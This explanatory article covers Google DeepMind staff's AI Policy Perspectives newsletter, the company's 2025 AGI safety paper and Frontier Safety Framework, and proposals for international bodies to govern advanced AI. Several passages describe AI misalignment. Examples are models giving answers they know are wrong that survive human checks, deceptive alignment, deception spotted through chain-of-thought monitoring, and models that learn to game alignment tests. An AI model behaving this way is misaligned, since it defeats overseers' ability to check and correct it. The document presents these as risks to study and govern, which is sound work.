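# The AI Policy Perspectives newsletter on governing AGI and coordinating between countries

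## What the newsletter is and whose views it carries

*AI Policy Perspectives* is a free newsletter about AI policy and governance, published by email and online through Substack. Members of the policy team at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, run it and write much of it. They say they do so in a personal capacity, meaning that the views are the writers' own and not their employer's. People outside the company read it partly because of its connection to Google DeepMind, which is one of a handful of firms with the stated aim of building artificial general intelligence. The company's policy staff spend their working days on how governments should respond.

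Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks, though other definitions are slightly more or less demanding. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), a survey of 51 experts on what AGI developers should do, uses the term for systems that match or beat human performance "across a wide range of cognitive tasks", which could be considerably fewer than most. Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* (2025) sets a higher bar, describing AGI as "better-than-human level AI". Two people who agree that AGI is close may therefore have different systems in mind.

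A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A safety institute is a government body that tests advanced models and researches their risks. Britain founded one in 2023 and now calls it the AI Security Institute. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

### Authors, age and formats

In June 2026, the newsletter directory Reletter listed 88 issues of *AI Policy Perspectives* and put its founding three years earlier, around 2023. That is an average of one issue every twelve or thirteen days. The newest issues listed came out about a week apart, and Reletter classes the newsletter as a weekly, so it probably comes out more often now than in its early days. If it stayed weekly, the hundredth issue came out around the start of September 2026.

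Reletter lists seven authors for the newsletter, along with their short descriptions of themselves. Five say they work at Google DeepMind. Conor Griffin does AI policy research there, Don Wallace works on policy development and strategy, and Tom Rachman is an AI policy writer. Julian Jacobs is a researcher at the company and a doctoral student at Oxford, and Séb Krier describes himself as "in house jester at DeepMind". Theo Brown lists interests (fusion, AI, human flourishing) but no employer, and Julia Haas left the description blank.

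Some pieces are signed policy essays. In one, Griffin, Wallace and Brown argue that science needs "data stocktakes", opening with the Joint European Torus, the fusion experiment at Culham in Oxfordshire. Other pieces are closer to magazine features and cover some history before turning to AI. The series "Four Interesting AI Safety & Responsibility Papers" picks out recent research that the editors have seen people discussing. It is meant to be monthly and had reached its fifth instalment by late May 2026, so it probably began around the turn of the year. People outside the seven regular authors also appear, such as Ardi Janjeva in an issue on crime.

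### How much of it concerns AGI

Reletter's June 2026 entry gives a title and a few opening lines for each of the five newest issues it lists, and the descriptions below are based only on those. The dates are approximate and are counted back from the football piece, which appeared the week before the World Cup began on 11 June.

| Issue | Date (2026) | Subject | Bearing on AGI governance |
|---|---|---|---|
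| The World Cup & AI | Early June | Football and AI | None apparent |
| Four Interesting AI Safety & Responsibility Papers (#5) | Late May | New research, including tests of AI agents on "messy" real-world tasks and the risks of a model in the Chinese Kimi family | Closest of the five: both topics matter to anyone who has to test or regulate frontier models |
| AI for Criminals | Second half of May | How criminals take up new technology, from telegraph fraud onwards | Misuse of AI, a concern of safety institutes |
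| Good Under the Hood? | Around early May | Whether large language models can be moral | The values of AI systems, with no sign of an institutional proposal |
| Science Needs AI Data Stocktakes | Around early May | Data for scientific AI | Science policy |

None of these is mainly about international institutions, safety institutes or frontier regulation. The digest of safety papers comes closest, but its ideas are those of the researchers whose papers it covers. The newsletter's editors selected the papers and added commentary.

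The newsletter's writers had occasion to write about coordination between states in those weeks, as the United States and China had recently held a summit. On 2 June, Frazier and Larter (2026) discussed international coordination after the summit on *Scaling Laws*, a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare. They also discussed Google DeepMind's partnerships with national governments and the role of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading AI developers. Owen Larter is Google DeepMind's head of frontier policy, so the subject was under discussion at the company while the newsletter's writers were mostly writing about other things.

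These five issues are limited evidence about the newsletter as a whole. They make up under 6% of its 88 issues and all come from about a month, so it could easily have run a string of pieces on AGI treaties in 2024 or in the autumn of 2026 without any of them appearing in the sample. But in the spring of 2026 its subject was AI and society at large, not the running commentary on AGI that a newcomer might expect from an AGI laboratory's policy newsletter.

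The authors have also published outside the newsletter, and some of that work comes closer to the governance of advanced AI. None of the following is a newsletter issue:

- **November 2024.** Griffin, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *A new golden age of discovery*, surveyed how scientists use AI, on Google DeepMind's own website. They report that one in three postdoctoral researchers uses language models for tasks such as literature reviews and coding. This is science policy, and it matters here mainly for its disclaimer.
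- **July 2025.** Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, traced British AI regulation for a forthcoming book. They place Britain between the EU, which is more cautious, and the United States, which they find less willing to address risks, and they credit it with a leading role in coordinating work on AI safety. The byline carries the name of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. The third author is probably the newsletter's Tom Rachman, though the shared name is the only evidence for it.
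- **September 2026.** Julian Jacobs and Alex Imas assessed eleven policies for managing the economic disruption that advanced AI might bring, in an essay for the DeepMind Institute called *Economic policy for AGI*.

The chapter on Britain is the only one of the three that deals directly with frontier regulation. It has two co-authors from outside the newsletter, so it would be a mistake to attribute its judgements to *AI Policy Perspectives*.

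### How far a piece speaks for the company

The newsletter's notice to readers has appeared in more than one wording. *AI Policy Perspectives*, an undated entry in the newsletter directory Sidestack, reads "Organised by members of Google DeepMind's policy team in a personal capacity". The version on Reletter in June 2026 read "Contributions from a range of thinkers", also all in a personal capacity. The Sidestack wording is probably older, since the newsletter seems to have broadened its range of writers over time.

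The shorter Reletter version of the disclaimer leaves out the employer's name, so readers learn that the views are personal but have to look up the writers to find out where they work. It also applies to the contributions themselves, including those by guests, whereas the Sidestack version applies to the people who organise the newsletter. The Sidestack version was more useful for weighing a piece because it named the writers' employer and made clear that the company did not endorse their views.

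The DeepMind Institute makes a good comparison, because its authors overlap with the newsletter's and its notice is blunter. Google DeepMind launched the Institute on 16 September 2026 as a site for essays about a world with AGI. It opened with five:

- an introduction by Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis, two of DeepMind's founders, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive;
- a case by Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan for keeping the written reasoning of AI models open to monitoring, so that people can spot deception in it;
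- the essay by Jacobs and Imas on economic policy;
- a proposal by Stephen Cave for a modest, pragmatic kind of utopianism;
- Hassabis's proposal for testing frontier models, which had first appeared on the social network X.

At the foot of the page, the Institute describes these as conversation starters that "should not be read as Google's official view". The newsletter's notice only implies this.

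Readers do not always heed such notices. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026), an article on the technology site The Next Web, carried the summary "AGI is close, Google DeepMind says". A year earlier, Axios had used the words "Google argues" to present the case made in the company's 2025 paper on technical AGI safety, which individual researchers had signed. Neither outlet was being unreasonable, since a company that hosts and promotes a text gets some of the credit and blame for it, even with a disclaimer. But readers who learn about these documents from the press will think Google has taken more positions than it has.

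The newsletter's writers say they don't speak for the company, but Google publishes its own views elsewhere. In *A pragmatic approach to AI governance in America*, a policy paper written in the first person plural, Google separates the national security risks of frontier AI from the economic and social effects of AI in wide use, and argues that the two need different regulatory regimes. The paper draws on Google DeepMind's work on frontier governance. Google also keeps a public page on AI policy, with an entry headed "Our views on AGI's potential".

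The texts can be put in a rough order, from those that speak most fully for the company to those that speak least for it:

| Kind of text | Who is speaking | What follows for the company |
|---|---|---|
| Company rules, such as the Frontier Safety Framework, on spotting and handling dangerous capabilities in its models | Google DeepMind | A commitment about its own conduct, which it can revise |
| Official policy papers and pages | Google, as "we" | Positions it can be expected to defend before lawmakers |
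| Interviews with policy chiefs, such as Larter's | An official, under a job title | A public line, with room to adjust it |
| Essays by the chief executive | Hassabis | A strong hint of direction |
| Signed research papers, such as the 2025 AGI safety paper | Teams of researchers | A view of the problem that the company is willing to publish |
| Staff essays on the company's sites | Individuals, under a disclaimer | Very little |
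| *AI Policy Perspectives* | Individuals and guests, on an outside platform | Nothing |

The essays by Hassabis, the chief executive, are the hardest to rank. His proposal now carries the same disclaimer on the DeepMind Institute site as Cave's essay on utopia, so the two have equal formal standing. But Hassabis runs the laboratory and can assign its staff to work on the idea immediately. That seems reason enough to rank his essays above research papers with more authors and far more detail, although someone who cared only about formal commitments would rank them lower.

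Staff essays can also blur the line between personal views and company statements. Griffin and colleagues attach a note to their 2024 essay saying that all views "belong solely to the authors", but they write as the company when they open it by praising the creators of "our AlphaFold 2 system", the protein-structure program that won Hassabis and John Jumper a share of a Nobel Prize.

That essay is also some of the best evidence that the newsletter reflects the policy team's thinking. Griffin and Wallace wrote about AI in science on the company's website in 2024. About eighteen months later, they and Brown wrote about data for scientific AI in the newsletter. Griffin and Wallace are unlikely to hold different opinions on the subject at work and in the newsletter. Jacobs also writes for both the newsletter and the Institute. What the company's policy staff publish in their own names therefore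 gives some indication of which ideas interest them and which they might one day urge a government to adopt.

The newsletter binds nobody, so a minister could not hold Google DeepMind to anything in it. Some contributors do not work there, and an issue that rounds up other people's papers shows what the editors noticed, not necessarily what they believe. Staff who write in a personal capacity presumably still want to keep their jobs, so the newsletter will tend to carry the staff opinions that the company tolerates. If its writers never called for a legal cap on the computing power used for new models, for example, an outsider could infer almost nothing about how many of them favour one.

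The writers' position inside Google may also be changing. *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (DIGITIMES, 2026) reports that Google planned to move a responsibility team of roughly 90 people out of DeepMind in early September 2026 and into its global affairs organisation, closer to the company's lobbying. Some employees worried that the team would lose independence. If any of the newsletter's writers moved with it, they now work beside Google's lobbyists, and readers would have somewhat more reason to ask how personal their opinions are.

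The two readings answer different questions, so there is no need to choose between them. If a piece in the newsletter argued for an international agency to inspect frontier models, that would be decent evidence that somebody close to Google DeepMind's policy work thinks the idea is worth defending in public. Evidence on whether the company would back such an agency in a negotiation has to come from a more authoritative source.

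## What the 2025 AGI safety paper covers and what it leaves to governance

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, published in April 2025 by Shah, Irpan and colleagues, is a plan of more than 100 pages for building AGI without catastrophe. Its thirty authors, nearly all at Google DeepMind, include Shane Legg and Séb Krier, one of the newsletter's regular writers. They present the plan as Google DeepMind's own approach, which gives it more weight than most signed papers, but they also call it a research agenda with many open problems.

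The plan covers only severe harm, meaning incidents that significantly harm humanity. Human extinction would count, a self-driving car crash would not, and Shah and colleagues leave society to decide the cases in between. For lesser risks they would rather release a technology in stages, watch what goes wrong and then tighten the rules. They warn that premature regulation can backfire, and cite airline deregulation as a change that brought large economic benefits without making flying less safe. Waiting to see what goes wrong doesn't work for severe harm. Manhattan Project scientists, for example, worried that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere, and they had to rule that out by calculation before testing one.

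### What the authors assume about AGI

Shah and colleagues focus on "Exceptional AGI", a system that matches or beats the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Most definitions of AGI require a less capable system.

The 2025 AGI safety paper expects today's methods, which rely on more computing power, more data and better algorithms, to remain dominant, and it sees no reason for progress to stop at human level. It describes the timing as highly uncertain but finds it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030. It therefore favours safeguards that developers can add to existing systems at short notice. Its evidence includes surveys that asked AI researchers when machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined answer was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023.

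They also think AI could speed up its own development, and they use a simple growth model to show when this would happen. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and c a fixed stock of computing power. If AI does all the research, the research effort is c times A, and efficiency grows as

dA/dt = θ · c^λ · A^(1 + λ − β)

Here θ is a constant, λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the software improves. If λ is larger than β, growth keeps accelerating even with no new chips. The best data come from computer chess, where λ/β is about 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, only about one standard error below the critical value of 1. In four other areas of software the median estimates are above 1, though not by a statistically significant margin. The model leaves out the computing power that experiments need, so it overestimates growth.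 Shah and colleagues conclude only that runaway growth is plausible enough to plan for.

Finally, they assume that capabilities will not jump suddenly when computing power and research effort rise gradually. This lets them put off the problem of superintelligence, since they expect to see it coming. But they don't assume any limit on how much progress can happen in a year. Researchers with AI assistants might keep up with ten years of progress in one, but a parliament probably couldn't, so the assumption of gradual progress is much more reassuring about safety research than about legislation.

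### The four risk areas

Shah and colleagues sort risks by the kind of remedy they need. The areas overlap, and one incident can belong to several.

| Risk area | How the harm arises | Example | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user directs an AI system to cause harm, against the developer's intent | A hacker uses AI to attack critical infrastructure | In depth |
| Misalignment | The AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend | A system gives answers it knows to be wrong, and they survive human checks | In depth |
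| Mistakes | The AI system causes harm without knowing that it will | An agent running a power grid burns out a line that needed maintenance | Mostly set aside |
| Structural risks | Many people, organisations and AI systems interact, with no single one at fault | Humanity gradually loses control as AI takes over political and economic roles | Set aside |

The 2025 AGI safety paper gives mistakes little space because ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and gradual release, already makes severe harm from human error very rare. It leaves out structural risks because each tends to need its own remedy, often new norms or institutions that no AI developer can create alone. That is a reasonable division of labour for a technical paper, but it gives the least attention to risks that mainly need non-technical solutions.

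Shah and colleagues classify loss of control by how it happens. They treat it as misuse if terrorists deliberately set an AI system loose, and as misalignment if the system breaks away against everyone's wishes. If people hand over one decision after another to AI until they no longer govern themselves, it is a structural risk, which the plan does not cover.

The safeguards against misuse begin with testing whether a model can do something dangerous. If it can, the developer limits access, protects the model from theft and has a team try to break the defences. To guard against misalignment, the developer trains the model to pursue the intended goals, using AI to help people judge its work. The developer also limits the damage the model could do if that training fails. In both cases, the developer should produce a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is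 safe.

### What is left to governance

Shah and colleagues call technical work "only half of the picture" and governance "equally if not more important". They worry that competition will cause a race to the bottom on safety, and that restraint by careful developers may achieve little if a reckless one pushes ahead. To prevent this, they want broad agreement on standards and best practices, and they hope the paper will contribute to it. In their passages on governance, they don't name a body that would set those standards or a penalty for ignoring them.

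Better alignment methods would give governments one tool. Regulators could require behaviour that is hard to define exactly, such as never helping a user to defraud someone, because developers could train models to follow the spirit of the rule.

By September 2026, people at the company were discussing stronger measures. The DeepMind Institute's first essays raised the possibility of a coordinated slowdown of frontier models, according to 24matins' *Google DeepMind lance un institut dédié aux enjeux de l’AGI* (2026).

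### One careful developer among five

Suppose five companies each have a model that could help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen. One of them restricts its biology features to vetted scientists. The vetting catches nine in ten would-be attackers, but it costs money and drives away some customers.

If only one of the five companies vets its users, attackers use another company's model and the vetting prevents almost no attacks. The same is true if four companies vet their users and the fifth doesn't. Shah and colleagues say of misuse in general that an adversary can switch to the less secure system. If the careful company's model is well ahead of the others, vetting gains some time until a rival catches up.

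Even vetting by every company is not enough if the companies work separately. An attacker who applies to all five, with a 10% chance of passing at each, has about a 41% chance of passing at least once. If the companies share the names of people they have refused, that chance could fall back towards 10%.

With misalignment, by contrast, a company can reduce the danger by acting alone. If five companies' models are equally likely to escape control, a company that makes its own model safe removes up to a fifth of the total danger, whatever the others do. Competition still matters here, because that company may lose customers to cheaper rivals.

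A company can use the technical plan to decide which safeguards to build and how to test them. Making the fifth company pay for those safeguards, and getting all five to share their records, requires an agreement or a law.

Companies do sometimes accept such costs without one. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some training to improve safety after a wave of incidents with misaligned models. So competition does not rule out restraint, but how two companies reacted to recent incidents is weak evidence of what a third would do before anything had gone wrong.

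Developers may soon have to choose between keeping a model's reasoning readable and improving its performance. Many AI models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. In their DeepMind Institute essay "The case for reasoning transparency", Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan argue for keeping these steps open to checks for deception. They also co-wrote the 2025 paper, which lists such externalised reasoning among design choices that may make a system safer but worse in other ways. If a rival found that models worked better when they reasoned in a form nobody could read, developers who kept the text readable would be at a disadvantage.

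Researchers at competing companies already agree that this safeguard is worth protecting. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls it a "new and fragile opportunity". Its co-authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Britain's AI Security Institute. That is a promising start, but co-authoring the paper does not commit their employers to protecting the safeguard.

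### The Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind turns part of this thinking into company rules through its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). The framework sets "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without extra safeguards. The newest version on the company's list in July 2026 was 3.1, published on 17 April 2026.

A model reaches one such level if it gives people with low or medium resources enough help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack to severely increase the expected harm. It reaches another if it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. Other levels cover cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and a marked acceleration of AI research.

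The company sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level. When a model reaches the alert threshold, staff assess how close it is to the critical level and prepare a response. If it reaches the critical level, they add safeguards and write a safety case, and an internal governance body must accept the remaining risk before the company releases the model externally. Some risky internal uses need the same approval. If a model at a critical level poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, the company "aims" to share relevant information with the authorities, which is a weaker commitment than a duty to report.

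The Framework has changed a good deal since 2024:

- Version 1.0, from May 2024, covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents.
- Version 2.0, from February 2025, addressed deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developer's goals while pursuing others, as AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* summarises.
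- Version 3.0, from September 2025, added harmful manipulation.
- Version 3.1 added lower "tracked" levels for significant but less than severe harm. It also merged misalignment with machine-learning research and raised the recommended security for several kinds of dangerous model.

Google DeepMind recommends a minimum level of security for each critical capability, but writes that these recommendations will be "of limited social utility" unless the whole frontier AI field applies them. It recommends very strong protection against theft for a model that could automate AI research, but stresses that the whole field must adopt it.

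When Google DeepMind judges whether a release is acceptable, the Framework also lets it consider whether other companies have already released similar models with weaker safeguards, since one more such model would add little risk. This reasoning is sound for a single release, but if every company followed it, each could cite the others' weak safeguards to justify its own. Common minimum standards would remove that excuse, but the Framework can't supply them.

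The basic method is already widespread. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, counts twelve developers with published policies of this kind. The policies share several elements, including capability thresholds, but each company applies its own. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the April 2026 update, welcomes the new tracked levels and stronger security but finds the governance section thin and outside accountability limited. The criticism seems fair, since the framework's governance section is a single short paragraph about internal reviews.

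### Governments that become too strong or too weak

On structural risk, Krier's other work goes well beyond the 2025 paper. Shah and colleagues list examples, from people losing their sense of achievement to dictatorships that become impossible to remove, but leave them for future work. A month before the paper came out, Krier had published a full argument about one of these risks with Justin Bullock and Samuel Hammond, in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*.

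Bullock, Hammond and Krier start from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea that liberty survives in a "narrow corridor" where the state and society are both strong enough to check each other. AGI could push a country out of the corridor on either side. A government could use it to watch everyone and enforce every rule, without needing officials who might refuse an order. Or private groups using AGI could become so capable that the government lost its authority over them. The three authors examine these dangers in the automation of officials' decisions, the redesign of public agencies and changes in how citizens influence their governments. They recommend technical safeguards, institutions that combine people and AI, and rules that can adapt.

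Solving misalignment would not remove either danger, and it could make the first one worse, because an AI police force that faithfully obeyed orders would be ideal for a tyrant. Restricting powerful models to approved users, as a safeguard against misuse, keeps them from terrorists but gives more power to whoever does the approving. Releasing them to everyone spreads that power but gives terrorists access too. This is a strong reason to treat governance as more than a way of spreading good technical practice.

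Structural risk may also be a larger share of the problem than the 2025 plan allows for. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, suggest that AGI may arrive as societies of AI agents that can do more together than any single model can. Shah and colleagues had noted a related weakness in their plan, that safeguards on one part would no longer block access if dangerous capabilities came from combining easily copied parts. In that case, more of the danger would come from interactions that no single developer controls.

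### Where the newsletter overlaps with the plan

The titles and opening lines on Reletter allow a comparison of subjects but not of conclusions.

The fifth digest of safety papers includes an item on "messy" tests for AI agents, which relates to a weakness that Shah and colleagues admit in their own methods. Developers can't ethically check whether an amateur could build a bioweapon with a model's help, so they use substitutes, such as multiple-choice questions about making a pathogen. Messier tests could narrow the gap between substitutes and real tasks for some abilities, but not for the most dangerous ones.

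The Kimi model in the same digest belongs to a family whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are often free to download. Releasing weights is a severe form of the problem of the fifth company, because nobody can restrict access to the model afterward. Shah and colleagues also cite research showing that outsiders can easily remove the safeguards trained into such a model.

Two other issues go beyond the plan's scope. "AI for Criminals" opens with crimes that happen regularly, so they fall below the plan's bar for severe harm, but governments still have to deal with them. Shah and colleagues define misalignment by what the developer intended, so a model that faithfully served a wicked developer would count as aligned. "Good Under the Hood?" addresses the broader question of whether a model can be moral, which becomes more important as states and companies hand decisions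 to AI.

### Criticism and the 2030 date

When the 2025 paper came out, outside researchers told the news site TechCrunch that they doubted its premises. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, thought the concept of AGI was too vague to evaluate with scientific rigor. Matthew Guzdial, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, saw no evidence that AI could repeatedly improve itself.

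The paper partly answers Khlaaf. The 99th percentile of skilled adults is a fairly clear standard, but "a wide range" of tasks is not, so two experts could still disagree about whether a system had met the definition. The safeguards depend less on the term "AGI", because they respond to particular dangerous abilities. Guzdial's objection was reasonable in 2025, when the paper called the evidence inconclusive, but it has weakened since. By September 2026, Cotra was saying that AI progress was already very fast and seemed to be accelerating.

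Cotra's own concern is a harder problem for the plan. She argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that good scores on alignment tests may only show that models learned in training to pass them. Shah and colleagues agree that much of this science is immature, but they still want developers to justify AGI with safety cases. An outside inspector can't verify a safety case if nobody knows how to make the measurements it depends on.

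The expected date has moved closer. In 2025, Legg and his co-authors called powerful AI by 2030 plausible. 虎嗅网's *当资本与政治争夺AI，谁有权决定它相信什么？* (July 2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, reported that Legg expected the remaining gaps in large models' abilities to close within one to three years, or by mid-2029 at the latest. It put Hassabis's forecast for AGI at three to five years. In September 2026, Legg, Hassabis and James Manyika introduced the DeepMind Institute with the words "As we near AGI". These forecasts are not directly comparable, because closing the gaps in today's models may be easier than matching the top 1% of skilled adults. But Legg now seems to expect what he and his co-authors called plausible in 2025. On that timetable, an international agreement that took five years to negotiate would probably come too late.

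## The case for international institutions

The newsletter's spring 2026 issues do not appear to propose an international body to govern AI. The fullest case for one from people close to the newsletter is an earlier paper, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). It describes four bodies that states might create and the difficulties each would face. Three of the eleven authors (Lewis Ho, Joslyn Barnhart and Allan Dafoe) worked at Google DeepMind. The others included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's Miles Brundage. The paper acknowledges Krier's input, the only visible link between it and the newsletter.

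*DeepMind: Exploring institutions for global AI governance*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, presents the paper as DeepMind's own work and states that the world needs a multilateral solution. Ho and colleagues are more cautious. They think international institutions may be necessary but don't claim to have found the best set.

The idea predates Ho and colleagues' paper. They cite a 2018 essay calling for an intergovernmental panel on AI, and OpenAI's leaders had proposed a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) earlier in 2023. The paper's contribution was to work out which jobs need to be done internationally and which kind of body could do each.

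### Why national rules may fall short

Caution by one country, like caution by one company, offers limited protection because attackers can use a model from somewhere else. Each government also has a reason to be lenient with its own companies, since strict rules might help a rival take the lead.

Many countries lack the computing power, internet access and trained people to make good use of AI. Companies may build models that work badly in those countries' languages, or charge more than people there can pay. Developers may also refuse to export to places with unsuitable rules.

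Hassabis has made the same argument in stronger terms. At the South by Southwest festival in London, he called international cooperation essential for governing AI but said geopolitical tensions were making it harder, according to Digital Watch's *Google DeepMind chief urges smarter AI regulation*.

This is a good argument for coordination, but a weaker one for a worldwide institution. If only American and Chinese companies can build the most dangerous models, a deal between their governments would cover most of the danger. But such a deal would probably not be enough for long. Ho and colleagues cite an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. On that trend, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $1 million in four years, which many governments, companies and criminal groups could afford.

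### The four proposed bodies

A Commission on Frontier AI would bring experts together to assess what advanced AI can do, what dangers it poses and how to manage them, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses climate science for governments. Experts disagree sharply about AI's risks, which makes it hard for states to act together, and some of those risks may need action before anyone has seen the harm. But the IPCC draws on a mature science. For one recent assessment, 234 scientists from 66 countries used 14,000 papers. Research on the risks of advanced AI is much thinner, so experts chosen by governments would have less evidence to help them resist political pressure. Ho and colleagues doubt that a commission with broad political representation could build a consensus. They suggest that smaller and less formal panels might keep up with AI better.

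An Advanced AI Governance Organisation would set safety standards, help governments apply them and perhaps check that they do. Precedents include the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the IAEA and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering. The organisation would address states' temptation to undercut each other's rules. Checks could range from self-reporting, as in the Paris climate agreement, to inspections of large data centres. States would find intrusive checks hardest to accept. Ho and colleagues worry that international standards take a long time to write, while a frontier model can be outdated and widely available within a year. Since billions of people already use AI, the organisation would have to decide which systems to leave outside its remit.

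A Frontier AI Collaborative would acquire or build advanced AI and supply it to countries that the market serves badly. One precedent is Gavi, a partnership that negotiates bulk vaccine contracts for poor countries. More speculatively, the Collaborative could offer access as a reward for accepting safety rules, or use its own models to repair weak points in critical infrastructure. A model that could do that would be dangerous if misused, and distributing it widely would make it harder to protect. Ho and colleagues also question whether the Collaborative would be effective development aid, because access to a model does little for a country without the infrastructure and skills to use it.

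An AI Safety Project would gather leading researchers to make AI more reliable and harder to misuse. It would be modeled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and ITER, the international fusion project. The case for it is that everyone gains from safety research, so each company has too little reason to pay for it. But companies might not open their models to outsiders who could copy them. Researchers can design many tests through an ordinary interface, but they need a model's weights to study its inner workings. The project might also draw safety staff away from the companies building the most dangerous systems.

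*A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that enforcement is in short supply, not research, and that a centre without power over developers would not change their incentives. This is a fair warning to governments that might fund a laboratory instead of an inspectorate. It applies less strongly to the proposal by Ho and colleagues, who give enforcement to a different body.

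Other proposals go beyond these four. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review by Maas and Villalobos, sorts them into seven models, one of which covers stabilisation and emergency response. Ho and colleagues propose no direct counterpart, a significant gap if they are right that AI accidents could have global consequences.

### Promoting a technology and policing it

The Collaborative and the Governance Organisation could be a single body. The IAEA has both promoted and controlled nuclear technology since 1957, and *Can a dual mandate be a model for the global governance of AI?* (Law and Ho, 2023) considers what AI governance could learn from that combination. Combining the two roles is attractive because it gives states something in return for letting inspectors in. A country that promises not to acquire nuclear weapons can get help with nuclear power and medicine.

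But promoting a technology can work against controlling it. Two of the studies that Law and Ho cite, "Talking peace, making weapons" and "Spreading temptation", link peaceful nuclear assistance to the spread of nuclear weapons. The danger is probably greater with AI, because the same general-purpose model might help a chemist design either a medicine or a poison.

The IAEA also has less power than its reputation suggests. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) explains that the agency's inspectors report to a board of 35 countries, which can refer a state to the UN Security Council, but that the agency can't act against anyone itself. The United States and China both have a veto on the Security Council. A close copy of the IAEA would therefore have some power over smaller states but very little over the two countries with the most powerful models.

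Law and Ho don't recommend closely copying an existing institution. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, counts Law and Ho among those who think it inappropriate to replicate any single institution.

Horowitz and Kahn (2025) go further in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*. They think comparing AI to nuclear weapons inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors, and they disagree with Hassabis, who had cited the IAEA as a model. Their objection counts against putting all of AI under one agency, but it is weaker against a body that deals only with a handful of frontier models and leaves hospitals, banks and schools to their existing regulators.

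### Sharing the benefits

Researchers have worked out the benefit-sharing half of this bargain in less detail. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) says that basic questions about why and how states would share AI's benefits, and whether doing so is feasible, remain unexplored.

Several proposals tie benefits to good behaviour. Hatz describes "Chips for Peace", a plan by Cullen O'Keefe in which participating states would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and restrict supplies of key inputs to countries that stayed out. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) recommends a negotiated roadmap linking governance to fair access.

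Using access as a reward gives poorer countries a reason to join, but it makes their share of the benefits depend on rules written mostly by richer ones. Critics have long accused the nuclear regime of dividing the world in this way. A fairer bargain would give poorer countries a say in the rules as well as access to the models, though more members would slow decisions.

Google DeepMind has so far done much of its sharing of AI's benefits through agreements with individual governments. Its agreement with Britain covers public services, scientific discovery and national security. Such agreements are quicker to arrange than an international fund, but the company chooses its partners. None of the five essays that opened the DeepMind Institute is mainly about sharing benefits between countries.

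### Checking compliance

Nuclear inspectors look for physical material, but an AI model is a file that its owner can copy or hide, and its contents don't easily reveal what the model will do. Hatz finds concern about this throughout the literature.

The usual reply is to monitor hardware. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that a finished model may be intangible, but developing one takes hugely expensive equipment and energy. Hatz also reports a 2023 study of nuclear arms control by Baker, who thinks verification could become manageable if inspectors concentrated on chips and governments prepared the methods in advance. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, goes through the IAEA's methods one by one to see which could apply to AI.

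Hardware monitoring could establish narrow facts, such as whether a country had carried out a training run above an agreed size. It would reveal little about whether the resulting model was safe, and it couldn't stop others from obtaining a model once its weights were public. Falling costs would also make any fixed limit less effective. If a treaty covered only training runs costing more than $100 million, developers could build an equally capable model two years later for about $10 million, and the treaty wouldn't apply. Countries would have to keep lowering the limit, and inspectors would have to visit more and more sites.

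States may also fear that inspectors will steal their secrets. Ho and colleagues suggest that automated monitoring could check large training runs without exposing much else. They still expect hard negotiations and point out that attempts to agree on verification for the Biological Weapons Convention failed.

### Persuading rivals to join

Leicht argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that institutions designed before states want them are unlikely to succeed. The cost of the naval arms race after the First World War was not enough to stop it. The Washington Naval Treaty was signed in 1922, when Britain could no longer afford the race and America had little need for more ships.

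The history of nuclear weapons supports his argument. In 1946 the United States offered the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. In Hatz's account of the literature, the later Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable and saw an interest in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons.

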